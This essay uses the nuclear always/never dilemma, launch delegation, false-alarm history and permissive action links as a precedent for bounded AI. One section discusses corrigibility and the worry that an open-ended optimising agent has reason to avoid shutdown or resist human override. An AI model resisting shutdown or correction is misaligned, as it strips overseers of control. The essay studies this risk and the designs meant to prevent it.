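# The always/never dilemma in nuclear command and control as a precedent for bounded AI

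## The always/never dilemma and why it bears on bounded AI

Nuclear command and control is the set of arrangements by which a state manages its nuclear weapons, decides whether to use them and sends the order to the people who would fire them. Every state with such weapons wants them to work whenever the legitimate leader orders their use, even if the capital is in ruins and the telephone lines are dead. It also wants them never to work otherwise, whether by accident or because an officer in the field panics. The American political scientist Peter Feaver named the conflict between these aims the always/never dilemma. In his 1992 wording, which Arceneaux (2019) quotes in *Beyond the Rubicon*, leaders want "a high assurance that the weapons will always work when directed" and equal assurance that nobody will use them without authority.

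Engineers face the same conflict in hardware. *Always/Never*, a documentary by Sandia National Laboratories, one of the American weapons laboratories, is named after it. A bomb may lie dormant for decades and must then be ready at once on the president's command, but it must never go off through a fault, a mistake or malice.

The two requirements form a dilemma because most measures that serve one weaken the other. Nearly every nuclear-armed state claims to use some form of two-person rule, under which nobody can take a critical step alone. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, describe versions that need two simultaneous gestures and versions that split a code into halves. If a bank gives two clerks one key each to the vault, a single dishonest clerk can no longer rob it, but nobody can open it when one clerk is ill. Similarly, a missile unit under attack may be unable to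 carry out a valid order because the second key-holder is dead. This trade-off holds for most of the devices that matter here, though not for every improvement, since a sturdier radio link helps a real order arrive without making a false one easier to send. Arceneaux therefore slightly overstates the trade-off by writing as if any gain in reliability reduced safety and the reverse.

Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near-accidents in the American arsenal, concluded in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that political leaders had asked their commanders "to do the impossible". Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces the passage. Commanders had to be able to destroy a vast range of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, whether the United States had struck first or had just suffered a catastrophic attack. They were also never to have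 a serious accident or an unauthorised launch. Sagan judged that they performed worse than the public knew at the time, but better than anyone had a right to expect.

Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe "always/never" as a strict requirement that still applies to the American system. NC3 covers the people, procedures, sensors and links a state uses to manage its nuclear weapons and order their use.

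Feaver later added a third demand. He and Kenneth Geers, a specialist in cyber conflict, describe a "trilemma": nuclear weapons must always be available, must never go off wrongly, and must stay under far stricter civilian control than ordinary arms. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, they observe that some measures that keep civilians in charge make the other two demands harder to reconcile. One example is the American rule that reserves the decision to use atomic weapons to the president, which the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* identifies as first set down in a 1948 National Security Council paper. The rule helps meet the "never" demand, and Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, counts sole presidential authority among the measures meant to stop rogue commanders. But it also means that an enemy who can kill or isolate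 the president and a short line of successors may be able to stop the order from being given at all.

### Positive and negative control

Analysts use "negative control" for the measures that prevent accidental or unauthorised use, and "positive control" for those that make sure a valid order gets through and that the forces carry it out. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, described how the balance between them shifts. In peacetime negative control dominates, and he judged the procedures for it very successful. But a state that kept those procedures unchanged deep into a crisis would expose itself to defeat through the loss of its central command, so armed forces prepare to loosen negative control as danger rises. Formal alert procedures govern part of that change. The rest, in Steinbruner's account, happens spontaneously as scattered commanders respond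 to their immediate circumstances, and nobody can know its full effects in advance.

Two related terms describe who holds the means to fire. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the ability to use the weapons to themselves until late in a crisis. Under delegative control, lower commanders have that ability even in peacetime. Lewis and Tertrais stress that this physical ability is distinct from the legal authority to use the weapons. In most nuclear states, if not all, authority sits much higher in the chain of command than ability. A submarine captain, for example, may have everything needed for a launch on board but no authority to carry one out.

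Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, connects both pairs to what a nuclear force does when it loses contact with its controllers. A state that favours negative control tends towards assertive control and builds a fail-safe force, which does nothing when contact is lost. A state that favours positive control tends towards delegative control and builds a fail-deadly force, which moves towards attack. But he thinks sorting states into two categories has misled people. Someone other than the president has to fire the missile, so every state delegates at some point, and the useful question is when. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, accordingly adds a middle category, conditional control, for states that keep tight control of their weapons in peacetime and hand over the ability to use them early in a crisis. He considers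 assertive control the least dangerous arrangement for everyone, but the state that adopts it accepts weaknesses that might prevent it from answering a first strike.

### Retaliation, decapitation and the thirty-minute missile

Governments resist that trade-off because of how deterrence works. A state deters a nuclear attack by convincing the attacker that ruinous retaliation will follow, and the attacker will discount any retaliation that a first strike could prevent. Owning nuclear weapons is therefore not enough. Albert Wohlstetter made this point in 1958 in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, where he disputed the belief that two nuclear arsenals automatically cancel each other out and called the requirements of deterrence "stringent". A state needs assured retaliation, the ability to strike back after suffering a nuclear first strike.

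For a long time planners took this to be a problem about weapons. They hardened silos, counted missiles and sent submarines to sea. Bruce Blair argued in *Strategic Command and Control*, a book for the Brookings Institution, that they had neglected the system that would warn of an attack and direct the response. An attack on that system, called decapitation, kills the leadership or cuts its communications so that no launch order can be given. Steinbruner reported estimates that between 1 and 5 percent of either superpower's arsenal would be enough to incapacitate the other's command system, and thought 1 percent probably sufficient. Many individual weapons would survive such an attack, but without the organisation needed to use them to any purpose.

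The ballistic missile made all this much more pressing. In 1957 the United States and Canada completed a line of fifty-seven radar stations around the Arctic Circle to watch for Soviet bombers. According to Cortino and Murphy, the Soviet Union had by then developed a missile that could reach the continental United States in less than thirty minutes, and the radars were not equipped to detect it. The Congressional Research Service puts the flight time at about thirty minutes for missiles launched from Russian territory and perhaps half that for missiles launched from submarines close to the American coast.

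The president has only part of the thirty minutes to decide. Satellites and radars first have to detect the launch, officers have to assess whether it is real, and crews need time to carry out the order if the reply is to leave before the attack lands. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service put the time left for the decision at under ten minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, puts it at two to three minutes at best.

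These figures apply only to launching under attack, which a president could decline to do. The Congressional Research Service notes that a delayed reply was possible even in the Cold War, because bombers could leave their bases early in a crisis and missiles on submarines might well survive a strike on the homeland. Such weapons make up a survivable force, meaning one that an enemy cannot expect to destroy in a first strike, and they remove much of the reason to hurry. The fear of decapitation remains, because a submarine that survives the attack still needs either an order from someone alive or the means to act without one.

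Governments responded to that fear in several ways, each balancing "always" and "never" differently. They could put coded locks on the weapons and rely on communications to keep working, or grant launch authority to commanders in advance. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders after an attack had cut off the leadership.

### Bounded AI and its opposite

Artificial intelligence now presents a similar trade-off. Bounded AI here means an AI system whose goals, scope and authority are deliberately limited and which accepts correction and shutdown. Accepting correction and shutdown is called corrigibility. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues, in which a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". If the operators decide to switch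 the system off or change its goals, it does not work against them.

Parts of this are already ordinary practice. OpenAI (2025) lists control of side effects and "staying within bounds" among the ways its models can limit the damage from their own errors. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes legal bounds, with regulators measuring how much agency an AI system has and forbidding developers from building systems above a ceiling, modeled on emission standards or thresholds for nuclear material.

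The opposite of a bounded AI is an open-ended optimising agent, an AI system told to achieve an outcome as fully as possible, with few limits on means, scope or duration. The standard worry is that such an agent, even without malice, has a reason to avoid being switched off if its only goal is the outcome, because it can achieve nothing further once it is off. Researchers have tried to remove this reason through design. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes one approach, which sets up the agent's goals so that shutting down is best if somebody presses the off button and carrying on is best if nobody does, while the agent has no preference about whether the button is pressed. Such an agent would neither guard the button nor press it. The same paper judges this balance close to impossible to strike.

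Bounds limit what an AI system can do or how well it does it, and engineers face a similar trade-off with nuclear weapons. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, recommends a locked-down scope for jobs such as processing insurance claims, but acknowledges that the result is much less general-purpose than an open assistant. A similar trade-off arises in theoretical work on shutdown. One way to make a system accept shutdown is to leave it uncertain about what its operators want, so that it treats their intervention as information. According to work reviewed in *ARCHES*, too much uncertainty makes the system do its job badly, so the designer has to trade expected performance against confidence that the off switch will work.

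People disagree about whether anyone will accept that trade-off. Eric Drexler has argued that advanced AI may arrive as bounded services, each of which does one task and carries no goal over to the next. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that the market is pushing towards persistent agents, and that anyone who expects bounded services has to explain why that pressure won't prevail. It concedes that its own argument, about an agent's incentive to resist human override, applies only where goals persist. Both positions are mainly about commercial demand. Military rivalry could create stronger pressure, and there is some historical evidence on this.

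### Two readings of the nuclear record

If states under threat loosened control over their most dangerous weapons, it is unclear whether they would accept AI that stands down when told to or when it loses contact. Standing down on lost contact is the harder condition to accept, because an enemy could stop the system by cutting its link. Decapitation poses the same problem for a missile crew cut off from its commanders.

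On one reading of the record, states give up control once the pressure is high enough. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in stated emergencies when there was no time to reach him, and between his administration and Gerald Ford's up to seven senior commanders held some such authority. Feaver and Geers say this favoured "always" at the expense of both "never" and civilian control. Narang expects Pakistan, whose neighbour has a stronger conventional army, to hand its battlefield nuclear weapons over to their users early in a war. The temptation continued after the Cold War. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested that the United States consider an automated "dead hand" of its own, and O'Brien (2019) wrote *Whither Skynet?* to oppose them.

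The other reading is that states kept a surprising degree of control, given what they feared. Eisenhower reluctantly agreed to delegate authority in advance and wrote parts of the instructions himself. In Narang's judgement, no other nuclear power seems to have delegated as much as the United States, and China appears willing to risk its force failing safe rather than hand over the ability to launch early. Lewis and Tertrais say that even Perimeter has to be switched on and keeps a person in the decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* applies this reading to AI and argues that political leaders would never surrender the most important decision of their lives to a machine. On this view, Presidents Biden and Xi gave up nothing they had wanted when they agreed in 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The claim about leaders'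 psychology is too sweeping, since Eisenhower did surrender part of that decision, though to generals he could brief and dismiss.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as control. An advance grant of authority leaves the president legally in control. Feaver and Geers point out that the president sets its terms, as tightly as he likes, and can take command back if communications return. But the officer who receives it must hold everything needed to make an order look genuine to the people below him, so the same document can be read as keeping control or giving it away. The absence of an unauthorised nuclear strike does not settle the question, because a state can hand out the means to launch and be lucky in the people who hold them. Better evidence is what governments did when a safeguard threatened to get in the way of a launch, and whether they had another way to guarantee retaliation.

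## How making retaliation certain raises the risk of wrongful launch

A simple calculation shows how the two halves of the always/never dilemma conflict. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose a state gives each of n commanders the means and the authority to launch alone. Each commander has a probability s of surviving an enemy attack and still being able to act, and a probability q per year of launching wrongly, through error, panic or malice. Assume too that the commanders are independent, so one commander's death or wrongful launch doesn't make another's more likely.

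Retaliation fails only if the attack disables every commander, which happens with probability (1 − s)^n, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. By the same reasoning, the chance that at least one commander launches wrongly in a given year is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If s = 0.5 and q = 0.0001, then with one commander retaliation succeeds 50% of the time and the yearly risk of wrongful launch is 0.01%. With seven, the largest number of senior American commanders thought to have held such authority, retaliation succeeds 99.2% of the time and the yearly risk is about 0.07%. Over forty years, the risk of wrongful launch is about 2.8% with seven commanders and 0.4% with one.

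A second commander raises the chance of retaliation by 25 percentage points and a seventh by less than one, but each adds about 0.01% to the yearly risk of wrongful launch. Based on these numbers, a state that wanted to delegate would do well to stop at three or four commanders.

It could also require two commanders to agree. With only two commanders, wrongful launch becomes extremely unlikely, but retaliation succeeds only a quarter of the time. If any two of seven commanders can launch, retaliation succeeds when at least two survive, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − s)^n − ns(1 − s)^(n−1), or 93.8%. The same formula with q in place of s gives the chance that at least two go wrong in the same year.

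| Who can launch | Retaliation succeeds | Wrongful launch, per year | Wrongful launch, over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One commander | 50% | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| Any one of seven | 99.2% | 0.07% | 2.8% |
| Two commanders, both needed | 25% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Any two of seven | 93.8% | about 1 in 4.8 million | about 1 in 120,000 |

In the table, letting any two of seven commanders launch together does better on both counts than relying on a single commander, but this doesn't show that the dilemma is solved. Two survivors of a nuclear attack would have to find a working line to each other, and the tiny risk in the last row depends entirely on the assumption that commanders go wrong independently.

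### When delegation pays

The main reason to delegate is to deter an attack. If a state considers being attacked and launching wrongly equally bad, delegation is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of attack by more than it raises the yearly chance of wrongful launch. Going from one commander to seven adds about 0.06 percentage points to the yearly risk of wrongful launch, so it has to prevent about one attack every 1,700 years. A state whose yearly chance of being attacked is already below 0.06% cannot gain from delegating, even if doing so made attack impossible. Delegation also adds no deterrence against an enemy already deterred by an even chance of losing its own cities.

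A survivable force shrinks the gain from delegation further. Suppose submarines at sea would retaliate with probability 0.9 whatever happened to the commanders on land. Retaliation then fails only if both the submarines and the commanders fail to launch, so it succeeds 95% of the time with one commander and 99.9% with seven. Delegation adds five percentage points instead of 49, but the risk of wrongful launch it adds is unchanged. If the effect on deterrence shrinks in proportion, a delegation that would cut the yearly chance of attack by 0.2 percentage points without the submarines cuts it by 0.02 with them, a third of the wrongful-launch risk it adds.

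The 0.9 has to include the chance that someone with authority survives and can reach the submarines. More time raises that chance. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019), a former Pentagon official, treats surviving leaders and pre-delegation as alternative ways to authorise retaliation. He thinks the United States could reasonably wait many hours after a surprise strike while it re-established presidential control, and he would therefore rule out pre-delegation except under high alert. In his view, the most credible assessments of the mid-1980s already held that the American command system would deliver massive retaliation after a Soviet first strike.

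Other states may not be able to count on this. In *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, Press (2019) argues that better sensors are making mobile forces easier to find. He estimates that an attacker would have to hit about 500 targets to destroy American nuclear delivery systems, but the command system probably has only a few dozen critical points, and poorer states have fewer.

### What a crisis does to the numbers

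The weakest assumption in the calculation is that each commander's survival is independent of the others'. An enemy planning a first strike would try to kill all seven at once. If the attack kills either all of them or none, the chance of retaliation falls back to 50%, the same as with one commander.

Mistakes can have a common cause too. Suppose that once in 10,000 years a false report convinces every commander that war has begun. The two-of-seven rule then gives no protection, because all seven commanders make the same mistake. The yearly risk rises from 1 in 4.8 million back to about 1 in 10,000.

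In a crisis, commanders are tired and frightened and expect an attack. If that raises q a hundredfold, to 1% a year, the risk with seven independent launchers also rises about a hundredfold, to 6.8% a year. Under the two-of-seven rule it rises nearly ten-thousandfold, to about 0.2% a year, because the chance of two mistakes grows with the square of q. The rule still helps, but it reduces the risk by a much smaller factor in a crisis, when the state needs it most.

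Delegating launch authority may also raise a state's chance of being attacked. Press describes how a state that fears for its arsenal disperses its weapons and decentralises launch authority, because dispersal helps little if launch still depends on one leader. An adversary may read these steps as preparation for a nuclear strike and decide to strike first. In that case delegation increases the risk of both wrongful launch and attack. Davis's exception for high alert therefore permits delegation when it is most dangerous, although that is also when a state has most reason to want it.

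### Launch on warning

A state can protect its ability to retaliate without relying on additional commanders if it fires before the incoming missiles land, while its leader is still alive and its own missiles are still in their silos. But a legitimate leader acting on a false report could then launch wrongfully, even if no officer goes rogue or panics.

People often call any such policy "launch on warning", but *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by an American naval officer, and *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) use the term more narrowly. In both, launch on warning requires detection by one family of sensors, either satellites or radars, while launch under attack requires detection by both. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars track the missile itself, so sunlight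 that causes a false alarm on a satellite should not cause one on a radar.

Waiting for the second detection is the safer policy, but it is also the easiest for a nearby submarine to defeat. Marsh estimated that the second detection would come between five and a half and nine and a half minutes after launch. The president would still have 14 to 21 minutes if the missiles came from Soviet territory, which is longer than most estimates. He would have three minutes at best, and possibly none, if a missile came from a submarine a thousand miles offshore.

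Governments have been vague, perhaps deliberately, about which policy they follow. Marsh wrote that the United States had a launch-under-attack policy. Davis says launch under attack was the operational default during the Cold War, whatever policymakers intended, and quotes Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, who called it "hair trigger and irresponsible". Barrett and colleagues assume that both superpowers required two kinds of sensor in calm times and accepted one in a crisis, though they acknowledge that analysts dispute this.

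### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American warning centre run jointly with Canada, dealt with suspicious signals in three stages. Duty officers first held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would bring in the president. NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983, which Marsh reproduces, add up to 999 display conferences about possible threats and six threat assessment conferences, and there was no missile attack conference.

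*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, an investigation by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives the causes of four of the six alerts. In October 1979 a radar picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one of them produced an unusual projection of where it might land. The other two alerts were caused by computer faults. Marsh writes that the sensor sites had no sign of a launch in any of the six cases, which cannot be right for the October and March events.

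On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software simulating an attack had somehow moved from a test into the live display, though newspapers said someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD could never reproduce the failure. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, without the president aboard. The radar sites detected nothing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that officers doubted the warning from the start because tensions were low that day.

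A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD kept its lines open by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip began replacing some with twos. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, saw warnings of two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, of more. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes every command post had decided that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of an attack, and command posts were receiving different numbers. Three days later NORAD set off the alarm again while trying to find the fault.

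One of these alarms reached the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. By Robert Gates's account, Brzezinski's military assistant woke him at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from calling President Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The 2012 account places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980.

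Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly recognised the machines' errors. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, likewise assured Carter that "human safeguards" would hold, but warned him to expect more false alerts. The National Security Archive cites Scott Sagan's objection that officers might have been jumpier if the fault had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tension. The senators also worried about the "always" side of the dilemma, and asked whether controllers busy tracing stray data could have recognised a real attack that followed it.

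In the American system, a false warning was less dangerous when it only put bombers on alert. According to a 1980 Pentagon memorandum published by the National Security Archive, the bombers' alert status had to rise on any missile warning, however unlikely. This was tolerable because crews could switch their engines off again, and commanders could recall a bomber even after take-off, which they could not do with a land-based missile.

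In September 1983 the Soviet warning system malfunctioned and showed incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Even if he had reported it as real, Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to launch, so The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) probably overstates his role when it says that only his doubt stopped a launch. Barrett and colleagues class the event with the American alarms that reached a threat assessment conference and went no higher. The timing was still frightening, because two months later the Soviet Union put its strategic nuclear forces on alert during a war scare that lasted several months.

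The American record provides fairly good evidence of how often machines err, but poor evidence of how often leaders would. An event serious enough to bring senior officers together happened about once a year. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a 1985 review by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that false events continued after NORAD had fixed the faults of 1980. No false alarm in the United States has ever reached a president, so how often a president would believe one is unknown.

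### Models of false alarms and missed attacks

In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four policies: launching on impact, after an attack assessment, under attack and on warning. For each, they calculated the probability that the United States would strike by accident and the probability that it would be unable to respond because its command system had failed or the attack had destroyed part of its forces. They then examined how much of one risk a state trades for the other when it stops waiting for impact. The chance of being unable to respond depends heavily on surviving forces, and they described their treatment of those forces as very crude.

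*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats a warning as evidence that should shift a prior belief, but cautions that such probabilities may be fuzzy because the evidence behind them is thin. A made-up example shows how much the prior matters. Suppose a sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives one false alarm a year. On an ordinary day, when the chance of attack is one in a million, an alarm raises it to about one in 2,800, and a sensible leader waits. If a crisis has already raised the daily chance to one in a hundred, the same alarm raises it to 78%. A leader who then launched would be reasoning quite well but would still have a 22% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

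Too much doubt is also dangerous. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) applies the same kind of reasoning to Pearl Harbor and finds that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts at the time misread.

Marsh's results make launch under attack look very safe. She assumed that false alarms arrive at random, at a rate of one a year. A dangerous coincidence requires a second alarm within 27 minutes of the first, which she calculated would happen about once in 19,467 years. Under launch on warning, a single alarm might be enough, so a president could have to decide whether to launch nearly every year.

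Both the 19,467-year figure and the two-of-seven rule assume that sensors give false reports independently. In 1987 Ashton Carter, later defense secretary, thought separate sensors were very unlikely to give false reports on the same day unless they shared a common failure mode, according to a summary by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018). The simulated attack of 1979 entered the system downstream of the sensors, where it could imitate all of them. Barrett and colleagues cite Bruce Blair's description of an even more troubling rule, under which NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two were enough for high confidence. In a severe crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce high confidence.

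*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) modelled such a crisis and reached a much more pessimistic result. It estimated that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. The estimate does not cover how often crises happen or whether leaders would fire. Marsh had already objected to earlier work by Crissey and Sennott because it counted every display conference as a false alarm and assumed that retaliation followed automatically if officers took too long to resolve one.

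Barrett and colleagues modeled the risk of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They multiplied the rate of false alarms by the chance that each one reaches the leadership and the chance that leaders then launch. The resulting yearly probability averages 2%, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. About half of the average risk comes from crises, which take up less than half a percent of the time in the model, so a day of crisis is hundreds of times as dangerous as an ordinary day.

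These estimates are probably too high, for a reason the paper partly concedes. For events that have never happened, the model initially treats every probability from zero to one as equally likely. The paper identifies one occasion on which leaders considered firing, when Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, and they did not fire. With only that case to go on, the model puts the average chance that leaders would fire the next time at one in three. However, the model also leaves out many ways the system could fail, which pushes its estimates down. History offers little help in choosing between high and low estimates, because by the paper's own test, 37 years without such a war rule out only average yearly risks above about 8%.

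The comparisons between policies are more useful than the totals. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each could convince the other that it had, the median yearly risk in the model would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%, because leaders would have more time to discover that an alarm was false. If only one country did so, the risk would fall to 0.5%. Neither country would have to give launch authority to anyone else, but each would give up the option of a short-range strike and would have to worry that the other might break the arrangement to gain surprise.

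## How permissive action links lock a weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) is a device that stops anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. It allows a government to station a weapon abroad, among people it doesn't fully trust, while a distant headquarters keeps the ability to use it. American laboratories developed the first PALs in the early 1960s, when the United States was placing nuclear weapons on the aircraft and missiles of its European allies.

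### American bombs on allied runways

Under NATO's sharing arrangements, allied forces flew the aircraft and manned the missiles, and the United States supplied the warheads. American law required the United States to keep possession of them. But some allied aircraft stood on quick-reaction alert with American bombs on board, ready to take off at the first warning.

In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Harold Agnew, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them. At an airfield in West Germany, he found a young American soldier guarding armed fighter-bombers. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the German pilots ran out to take off without permission. In Agnew's own recollection, related in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons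 Safety* (Burr, 2014), the soldier wasn't sure and Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs. In another version, the soldier said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, said in a closed session in September 1962 that the United States had only "token custody" of the weapons, according to a transcript published by the National Security Archive. He worried about sabotage and espionage in countries with unstable governments, and about what he called a "Colonel's Revolt", in which local officers would seize the weapons. At one base the Americans depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

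A change in bomb design had made custody more important. Plummer and Greenwood's *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* begins with the "separables", early weapons whose nuclear material stayed apart from the rest until shortly before use. A thief who took only the casing had no working bomb. By 1960 the laboratories were replacing them with sealed-pit weapons, which have the nuclear material permanently inside a shell of explosive. A sealed weapon could sit ready for years with little maintenance, which helped the "always" side of the dilemma, but anyone who took one had a complete bomb. A coded lock was a way to restore the protection that separation had provided while keeping the weapon assembled.

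### Kennedy's order of June 1962

During the tour Agnew suggested an electronic device with a master control that only Americans would hold. The laboratories began work when the committee came home. A memorandum of January 1961 describes a small coded switch, placed where it is hard to reach inside the weapon, that interrupts the arming circuits until it receives the right signal. Sandia National Laboratories' *75th History Highlights* (2024) dates the PAL's introduction to 1960, but that can only refer to the idea or an early prototype, because the White House still described the hardware as "development quality" in May 1962.

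Kennedy took his first formal step in April 1961, when he issued a memorandum on protecting NATO's weapons against unauthorised use (listed in FAS's *NSAM List*). According to the National Security Archive, he doubted whether the existing controls "actually conformed to law", and he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to allied forces until plans for the locks were under way. By 1 May 1962 he had decided to resume shipments, as officials told the Joint Committee at a meeting recorded in *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962).

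Four weeks later Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him a review of what a lock could achieve. It could stop a single deranged person from using a weapon, or it could satisfy the legal and political demand for American control. A better lock could keep American and allied troops from using weapons without authority during a crisis or a battle. The hardest task was to make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign state that had seized it. Wiesner thought this would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had yet developed one. He expected the available equipment to give "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual and to deter misuse by troops.

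He offered Kennedy five programmes. The narrowest, at about $3 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the allied aircraft on alert. The broadest, at about $23 million and due to finish in August 1964, covered all weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe, both allied and American, including those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. Kennedy chose the broadest on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the work ahead of almost everything else, but installation still ran years late.

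Holifield's committee had wanted locks, but not on American ships, where no ally could reach the weapons. He told the September session that Kennedy's advisers were too concerned about treating every NATO member alike. The government had already withdrawn one type of weapon from American alert aircraft because it had decided not to give that type to the allies.

The inclusion of American forces also offended officers. *When your security is too secure*, a 2025 post to a cryptography mailing list, attributes much of the military's resistance to generals who thought Kennedy too young and too liberal and took his order as a sign of distrust. The post says they were wrong, because the order came from worries about host countries and bases being overrun. That explains how the programme began, but Wiesner's list includes unauthorised use by "our own or allied military forces", so the generals were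 partly right about the distrust.

### What the code does and who holds it

A PAL works somewhat like the passcode on a phone, which can stop a thief from using the phone even when he has it in his hand. Entering the code enables the circuits that prepare the weapon for arming, according to DoD's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter from an American safety manual. The crew must still arm the weapon and drop or launch it. The manual describes the lock only as a way to delay deliberate misuse.

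Feaver distinguishes between the message that authorises the use of a weapon and the message that unlocks it. The codes that an American president carries help authorise use by proving who he is, but they don't unlock any weapon. Headquarters further down the chain hold the unlocking codes. When an order arrives, officers check a coded authentication to confirm that it is genuine, and the crew then also needs the unlocking code. Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a two-person rule at this stage too, in which the crew must enter two different codes together or almost together.

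A weapon on an allied aircraft also requires two separate authorisations. Under the 1996 manual, NATO commanders authorise the allied unit to carry out the mission, while American commanders authorise the American custodians to hand over the weapon and release it for use. The custodians hand it over only when a valid order has come through both channels. The allied pilot also needs a code that neither he nor the guard beside his aircraft ordinarily has.

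The government can choose which level of command holds the codes. Wiesner wrote that even the American officer guarding the weapon could hold them. Donald Cotter, a former Sandia engineer who became a senior Pentagon official, later explained that if too many people have the codes, the government loses control, but if only a few headquarters have them, an enemy can destroy those headquarters and leave the weapons locked. A PAL therefore makes assertive control possible but does not guarantee it, because if the crew has the code at hand, control is almost as delegative as it was without the lock.

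Cruder methods can also separate having a weapon from being able to use it. For years the Navy insisted that some of its weapons have a removable part, which the local commander kept until the decision to fire. William Stevens, a Sandia engineer who worked on weapon safety for about thirty years, writes that this was "intolerable" for missiles on submarines because it made them too slow to use. Other coded systems put the lock on the bomber or the missile launcher. The 1996 manual lists one such system, which crews must unlock before they can launch an intercontinental missile.

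PALs also had a military advantage, which eventually helped win officers over. Weapons concentrated in a few guarded depots are easy to destroy in a surprise attack. If the weapons are locked, commanders can scatter them in a crisis with less fear that someone will steal or misuse one. More weapons then survive an attack, which improves the chance of retaliation, provided the codes survive too.

### From combination locks to twelve digits

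The first locks were partly a stopgap. Some bombs could not easily be fitted with the new electromechanical switch, so Wiesner proposed covering the socket for an arming plug with a mechanical combination lock. For short-range missiles and artillery shells, he suggested storing the plugs in safes that would destroy their contents. His programme had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon whose small size and likely position near the front posed what he called a "particularly difficult problem".

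Later types had longer codes and more functions. Their designs remain secret, but the public record supports this outline.

| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | three to five digits | Blocks access to parts or circuits needed for arming |
| Category A | four digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; the crew plugs in a portable unit |
| Category B | four digits | For bombs; the crew can enter the code from the cockpit, and staff can check it, change it or relock the weapon; later models limit the number of tries |
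| Category C | six digits | Too many wrong codes disable the weapon |
| Category D | six digits, with several valid codes | Can unlock selected groups of weapons; has separate codes for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | twelve digits | Similar to Category D, with a longer code |

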